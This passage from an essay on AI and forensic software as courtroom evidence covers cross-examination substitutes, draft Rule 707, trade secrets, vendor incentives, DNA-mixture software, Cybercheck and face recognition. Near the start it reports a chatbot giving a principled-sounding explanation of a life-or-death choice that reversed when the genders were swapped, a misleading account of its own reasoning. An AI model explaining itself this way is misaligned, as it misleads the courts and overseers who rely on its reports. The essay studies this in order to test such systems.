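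But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should swerve and kill four women or carry on and kill four men. It chose to carry on, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A lawyer who heard only the first explanation would have found it principled and consistent, but the second run showed that it was unreliable. So a chatbot's explanation of its answer is useful for deciding what to test, and a court should give it little weight as evidence of how the chatbot reached that answer.

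### What can replace cross-examination

Cross-examination exposes bias, bad memory, poor eyesight and lies by making a witness answer new questions. Four other methods can do part of that job for a machine.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reruns with changed inputs | Whether a crop, a prompt or a single detail produced the result | A wrong answer that never changes |
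| Earlier inconsistent outputs | Instability, and answers that a party left out | Errors the system repeats every time |
| Logs | The version, settings, database, and edits to the image | How often the system errs, and anything nobody recorded |
| Independent test access | The error rate in conditions like those of the case | Conditions nobody thought to try |

**Reruns** come closest to questioning. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a useful test that changes the factors the model's reasoning called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a chatbot identifies the robber by a scar on his eyebrow, the defense can remove the scar from the picture and ask again. For the face search, the defense could try other frames from the same few seconds of video, or take the defendant's photograph out of the gallery and search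 again. If the next man scores 0.90, the defendant's 0.91 means very little. If the next man scores 0.40, the match looks stronger, though the robber may still be someone whose photograph was never in the gallery.

The drafters of Rule 707 also suggest using **earlier inconsistent outputs**. These might include a search last month that ranked the defendant fortieth, or nine chatbot answers that the other side did not use. The opponent has to know about these outputs to use them, so this method depends on the logs.

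Logs can show what people did to get the output, such as pasting in facial features in the case that Cuellar and colleagues describe. They can also show which version and minimum score the police used, and the published error rates are of little use without that information. A log of a model's written reasoning calls for more caution, given the hint experiments, but it is still better than the final answer alone.

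**Independent test access** is the only one of the four that can supply an error rate. A defense expert could film volunteers on the shop's ceiling camera, search for each one in a gallery that excludes them, and count how often the software returns a name. If none of n searches produces a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. That upper limit is about one in ten after 30 searches and one in a hundred after 300. Few defendants could pay for 300 searches, which is another reason to have an independent body qualify forensic software.

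Williams adds that testers who see only outputs will undercount failures. That is true of omissions in a legal brief, but it is less of a problem for the volunteers, because the expert knows that every name returned is wrong.

None of these methods would help with the officer's own choices, but ordinary cross-examination still works for those. A lawyer can ask him why he picked that frame, whether he had a suspect in mind before he searched, and what he told the witness before showing her the lineup.

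## Do evidence rules change what developers build?

By the time a lawyer questions an officer about a search that relied on software, the company that designed the software years earlier has decided what it logs, which tests to run and who may examine it. Evidence rules can influence those decisions because a company that sells to police has to anticipate trials. The theory is well developed, but there is little evidence that rules have changed actual products.

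### Preparing for a dispute

Parchomovsky and Stein (2010), in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior*, study how people act when they expect to end up in court. Judges and juries can rely only on information they can see and check, so people produce it even when doing so harms others. For example, a hospital may order a needless scan to show that it was careful, a landowner may let a harmful activity continue to collect better proof of damage, and police may let a crime go ahead to improve the chance of a conviction. Parchomovsky and Stein think this effect is widespread and hard to fix, but they concede that it also makes trials cheaper and more accurate, which sometimes outweighs the harm.

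If judges always ask about one well-known benchmark, a face-search vendor could spend its testing budget there, even though tests on ceiling-camera footage might prevent more wrongful arrests. Demand for logs has a better effect, because a company that keeps them only to satisfy lawyers still has records its engineers can use to find faults.

Some evidence scholars doubt that the law of proof should try to steer conduct outside court. *Evidence Law as a System of Incentives* concentrates on whether rules encourage people to create, present, forge or destroy evidence, and treats the broader aim of shaping conduct as an objection to answer. *The Perils of Evidentiary Manipulation*, a response to an article that Stein co-wrote, questions whether the legal system should use evidence rules for substantive reform. This concern is legitimate because a judge who excludes an accurate face match to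 punish a secretive vendor makes one verdict worse in the hope of improving later products. But for software, encouraging good evidence is hard to separate from steering conduct outside court, since a validation study or a log is both evidence and part of building the product properly.

The effect may also be weaker than the theory suggests. The standard example of doctors acting out of fear of lawsuits is ordering needless scans. Saks and Landsman (2020), in *The Paradoxes of Defensive Medicine*, call this a "presumed practice", though they note that many people believe in it. Frakes, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, suggests that doctors who earn more by doing more already have a reason to overtreat, which may reduce the law's influence. Sales targets and release dates could likewise reduce its influence on software companies.

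### Trade secrets

A vendor with excellent records may still refuse to disclose them. Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) describes developers who tell criminal defendants that how their tools work is a trade secret. Many courts have treated this as a privilege, a right to withhold evidence that a judge could otherwise order someone to produce. Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognize the privilege because it has no real historical basis, harms defendants, and protects companies more than trade-secret law itself does. She also considers it unnecessary because a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material, with penalties for leaks.

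*Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* (Samuelson, 2017) welcomed the argument and noted that judges could correct the mistake themselves, because they had created the privilege in most states. Few had done so. Courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington had all refused to give defendants the source code of forensic software on trade secret grounds, according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*. Members of Congress took up the proposal in the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021 (Wexler, 2025, curriculum vitae), but the bill did not pass.

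Developers answer that disclosure invites copying and that they would have less reason to invest without secrecy. Written Description (2017), a blog on patent law and innovation, gives two reasons secrecy matters so much to them. Companies have found it harder to patent data-driven forensic systems since the Supreme Court's *Alice* decision in 2014, and a 2016 federal statute strengthened trade-secret protection. The same blog summarizes Natalie Ram's contrary argument that developers of these tools don't need secrecy to innovate at an efficient level. *Elevating Corporate Profits Over Individual Liberty*, an essay in the Houston Law Review, adds a persuasive comparison with patent suits. Courts in those suits have generally limited trade-secret claims, even though the other side is often a direct competitor. A defendant who faces prison and doesn't compete with the developer should have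 a stronger case for access.

A more serious limit on Wexler's proposal is that ending the privilege would remove only one barrier. Police have their own secrecy doctrine, which lets them use the results of an investigative method without disclosing how it works. As *Law Enforcement Privilege* puts it, "You can't question a secret you haven't been told." Access to code also doesn't guarantee understanding, as the breath-test reviewers in New Jersey found.

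American rule-makers have left trade secret disputes over AI evidence to judges. According to the May 2026 agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the committee has decided several times that trade secrets are a question for the civil and criminal rules committees, neither of which appears to be working on it. The book quotes advice from Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman that judges should generally allow access under a protective order, because a party cannot offer AI evidence and also object to any discovery about it. The federal defender Nicole Owens warns in the same book that secrecy may otherwise become a reason to skip expert scrutiny, when it should be a reason for more.

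### When would a developer open its system?

The choice can be put as a simple model. It is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Let R be the yearly revenue that depends on courts accepting the system's output, q the chance of losing that revenue by refusing inspection, and C the yearly cost of opening the system. A company that cares only about money opens its system when

q × R > C

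The cost C includes staff time, legal fees and the risk of copying. Here are two very different companies:

| | Forensic vendor | General chatbot company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly revenue | $12 million | $10 billion |
| Share that depends on court use | 90% | 0.01% |
| Court-dependent revenue (R) | $10.8 million | $1 million |
| Chance of losing it by refusing (q) | 25% | 25% |
| Revenue at risk (q × R) | $2.7 million | $250,000 |
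| Cost of opening (C) | $1.5 million | $200 million |
| Choice | Open | Stay closed |

The vendor opens if q is above about 14 percent (1.5 / 10.8). The chatbot company stays closed even if refusal is certain to cost it all its court-dependent revenue. Courtroom rules therefore give the vendor a much stronger incentive to open than they give the chatbot company. They can still lead the chatbot company to make small changes. If a button that exports a full session, with the prompts and the model version, costs $100,000 a year, the company has enough reason to build it to protect the $250,000 at risk.

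*Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a Delaware patent case, illustrates how little pressure evidence rules put on companies whose main business is outside litigation. The judge excluded the opinion of a damages expert who relied on impact scores from Derwent, a commercial patent tool, and could not explain how it calculated them. The exclusion hurt the expert and his client, but the company behind Derwent, which sells patent data to businesses, probably lost nothing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported draft Rule 707, told the committee that output from mass-market AI companies would "rarely, if ever" satisfy the Rule 702 test. If so, the rule would keep poor evidence from juries without giving those companies much reason to improve their output.

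The value of q depends on the courts, and it is close to zero where judges admit output without asking how the system works or where nearly all defendants plead guilty. One lost case can raise it sharply. In its letter to the committee, the Justice Department complained that a Rule 707 ruling would apply to a whole tool, so a single defeat anywhere in the country could affect a crime laboratory in every later case. That is a fair complaint for a laboratory, but the same risk would make vendors take inspection seriously. Coleman expects police to prefer systems whose results they can use at trial, which would give those systems' vendors a competitive advantage. Jeffrey Fazio, a lawyer who is developing a product for this market, told the committee much the same thing.

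The model omits at least two important factors. First, it treats C as fixed, but opening a system costs little for a company whose product works and a lot for one whose product would fail. Economists who study litigation treat some evidence as a costly signal for this reason, so refusing to open a system becomes more suspicious as competitors open theirs. Second, the model leaves out damages. The new EU product liability rules require courts to presume a defect when a company withholds its records, which puts at risk the substantial revenue that chatbot companies earn from ordinary consumers.

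### DNA-mixture software

Forensic DNA software comes close to the vendor in the model, because its makers sell mainly to crime laboratories. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people, with parts of each profile missing. Programs such as TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, which public laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia developed, report a likelihood ratio:

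LR = (probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed) / (probability of the data if a stranger did instead)

A likelihood ratio of one million makes the odds that the suspect contributed DNA a million times higher, so the final odds also depend on the other evidence, as they do with a face match. The ratio itself depends on assumptions, such as how many people left DNA and which faint signals are noise, and the programs TrueAllele and STRmix disagreed in the Hillary murder case.

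The model predicts that such vendors will let outsiders examine their code once refusing becomes risky, but for years refusing was not risky. A California jury convicted Billy Ray Johnson largely on TrueAllele results, even though nobody outside Cybergenetics had examined the code. Courts elsewhere were also refusing requests for access, so the company could keep its code secret without losing anything.

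The position in New Jersey changed with *State v. Pickett* (2021). According to the opinion published by New Jersey Courts, prosecutors used TrueAllele to connect Corey Pickett to a murder, and their expert was the man who had designed the program. Cybergenetics had offered to let Pickett's experts read the code on a separate laptop and take handwritten notes, but they would owe $1 million if anything leaked. The program has about 170,000 lines, and at ten lines an hour one reader would need 17,000 hours, or roughly eight and a half working years. The trial judge refused to order less restrictive terms.

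On February 3, 2021, the New Jersey appeals court reversed, allowing an independent expert to examine TrueAllele's code before the judge decided on admissibility, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes the court as writing that "fundamental due process and fairness demand access." Within weeks, a federal judge in Pittsburgh ordered disclosure of the same code in another prosecution.

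On February 16 prosecutors asked the New Jersey court to reconsider, saying that it had relied on incorrect information (Cybergenetics, *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code*, 2021). The same day STRmix (2021) published a four-page rebuttal of what outside groups had told the court about the STRmix program, which Pickett's case did not involve. The rebuttal suggests that developers worry about rulings against competitors, though it is not a change to the software.

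The Pickett ruling let one defendant's expert read TrueAllele's code under a protective order and left the program's reliability for the trial court to decide. It did not let a university run thousands of difficult mixtures through the program and publish the errors. Researchers need a license for that, and the developer controls who gets one and on what terms. This is why Andrea Roth pressed the federal committee to mention research licenses in the note to draft Rule 707.

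The Justice Department objected that a general validation by outsiders is "meaningless" because each laboratory has to test the software with its own staff and equipment. Laboratories do need such tests, but an outside study can find an error that every laboratory shares, and a laboratory that checks its own tool has some reason to avoid the samples most likely to reveal the tool's flaws. Defending STRmix in a later murder case, the State of New Jersey complained that most of the defense's experts "have never even bothered to try STRmix". That argument supports wider licenses, because experts need a copy of the software if a court is to count this against them.

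STRmix has been more open than TrueAllele. Its developers publish the coding faults they find and let defense experts read the code under a confidentiality agreement. The same courts judge both programs, so evidence rules can't explain the whole difference. Public bodies created STRmix, and they may value secrecy less than the private company behind TrueAllele does.

The clearest case of outside pressure producing tests began with a scientific council rather than a court. In 2016 the council, which advised President Obama, reported that programs for interpreting DNA mixtures still needed evaluation by people independent of their developers. In 2018 the makers of STRmix and 31 laboratories published results from 2,825 mixtures. The paper's title calls it a response to the council, which is strong evidence that the report prompted it. But defense lawyers had been quoting the report to judges,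 so some of the pressure may have come through the courts. The laboratories ran the tests themselves, and a 2021 draft review by NIST still found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable DNA-mixture methods are.

New York City's laboratory had its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on the federal evidence committee, ordered the laboratory to let a defense expert see the code. The expert found a function that dropped some data from the calculation. The laboratory stopped using the program for new cases at the start of 2017 and switched to STRmix. The order may not have caused the switch, because the FBI expanded the set of DNA markers that laboratories needed from that same month, which would have forced a change anyway.

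### Cybercheck

Cybercheck looks at first like a failure of the model. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck reports to American police. The reports claimed to place a suspect's online profile at a particular location and time, using machine learning on publicly available data. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, said Cybercheck was more than 90 percent accurate. Police used it in thousands of cases, including murders with no physical evidence linking the suspect to the scene.

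Defense lawyers then asked how Cybercheck worked. In 2023 an Ohio judge excluded one of its reports after Mosher declined to disclose the methodology. A New York judge excluded another because prosecutors had not shown that the tool was reliable or accepted by experts. By the fall of 2024 prosecutors in several other cases had withdrawn reports when defense lawyers pressed for details. Mosher reportedly testified that the software did not keep the data behind its findings, so an expert would have had little to check even with the code.

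Under the model, a company that depended on court use should have opened its system. Perhaps opening it would have hurt the company more than it seemed, either because the secret was valuable or because inspection would have revealed serious weaknesses. An outsider can't tell which from the refusal alone. The company may also have needed courts less than its customers did. Police can buy a report as a lead and never mention it at trial, and the rulings didn't prevent that. The judges protected the defendants in front of them, which is the main purpose of excluding evidence, but there is no good public evidence that the rulings improved the product.

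### Face recognition after *State v. Arteaga*

The robbery in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) resembles the shop robbery used throughout these sections. In 2019 an armed man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey. State investigators found no match for the video, so they asked the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs.

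Arteaga's lawyers asked for the name of the software, its source code and error rates, the picture the analyst had searched with and any edits to it, the list of other candidates, and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused. The appeals court that had decided *Pickett* reversed, reasoning that the defense needed this material to challenge the identification. It allowed for a protective order to cover anything confidential.

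The list is close to what a defendant in Arteaga's position would need, and unlike draft Rule 707, it covers a match that prosecutors had used only as a lead. But the order applied to the prosecution, and the New York police held much of the material. The software company was not a party and had little to lose. A police force could respond by keeping candidate lists and recording edits, or by saying less about its searches, and neither the order nor the model shows which it would do.

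The case did not lead to a test of the software in court either, because Arteaga accepted a plea deal after spending almost four years in jail awaiting trial. He told a reporter that he had his children to think of. For the vendor, a case that ends this way has the same effect as one in which nobody questioned the software.

*Arteaga* also helps only defendants who know that a search took place. Legislatures can fix that more easily than judges can. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 requires prosecutors to tell the defense when police used face recognition in an investigation. Publicity about wrongful arrests was also pushing legislators toward such laws, so they shouldn't be credited to *Arteaga*.

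### What each position rewards

The main positions on how to classify AI output as evidence give developers different reasons to make a system inspectable, contestable and true to its stated function. Each position also tends to fail in its own way. The ratings below are judgments about incentives, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Position | Inspectable | Contestable | True to stated function | Main perverse incentive |
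| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document or record | Some, through logs | Weak | Weak | Certify everything and, with a presumption of correct operation, keep known faults quiet |
| Instrument reading with official approval | To officials only | Weak unless the device stores raw data | Strong | Fewer logs |
| Expert opinion | Good, if judges insist on outside access | Good, if the expert testifies | Strong, if tests resemble the case | Tests tuned to the courtroom; a hired expert as a formality |
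| Out-of-court statement | Weak | Strong where a person must appear | Weak | A human reviewer who approves every result |
| New category for machines | Depends on the tests | Good, if disclosure is automatic | Depends on the tests | Describe the product as something other than AI |
| Existing rules unchanged | Varies by judge | Varies by judge | Weak | Argue for the category with the lightest duties |
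| EU regulation, free weighing by the judge | To regulators | Partial | Moderate | Declare a flattering accuracy figure; avoid redesigning old systems |
| Approval for one use, as with drug tools | Good, if the file is public | Partial | Strongest | Narrow claims; postponed improvements |

Narrow claims are the most tolerable of these distortions. A vendor that validates its face search only for sharp, front-facing pictures gives police useful information. But it causes problems if it also labels the tool "for leads only", sells it to detectives who work mostly with ceiling cameras, and leaves them to decide what counts as a lead. A rule could limit this by barring prosecutors from using the output beyond its stated function, so that an overly narrow claim would make the tool less useful to the vendor's customers.

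Tests designed to succeed in court are harder to spot. The Justice Department warned that a company might invite a challenge to its product so that it could advertise the win. The vendor would choose a case with clear video and an opponent without an expert, then quote the ruling in every later case. The department offered this as a reason to reject draft Rule 707, but vendors can already do it with expert witnesses under Rule 702. A better protection than rejecting the rule is to have someone other than the vendor choose the test images and replace them regularly, and to have judges ask whether the earlier ruling concerned the same version and the same kind of footage.

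The committee's own reporter, Daniel Capra, worried about the formality problem. The agenda book gives the example of an expert who tells the jury only "I pushed the button and this report came out", and Capra doubted that rule-makers could specify what more the expert must say. They can require little more than that the expert be available for cross-examination. A vendor could meet that requirement by employing one witness who travels from trial to trial and has memorized its marketing material. The American Civil Liberties Union raised a related problem about paperwork, which often comes from the company selling the tool to the police.

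Capra also hopes that nobody will use Rule 707, and compares it to a road sign that says "Go Back", meaning back to a live expert under Rule 702. If lawyers called live experts instead, judges would rarely use the rule's list of things to examine, and the rule would affect vendors only if judges raised the same points with the expert. A judge could start by asking the traveling witness for the vendor's list of known faults, the error rate on footage like the exhibit, and the name of someone outside the company who has tested the current version.
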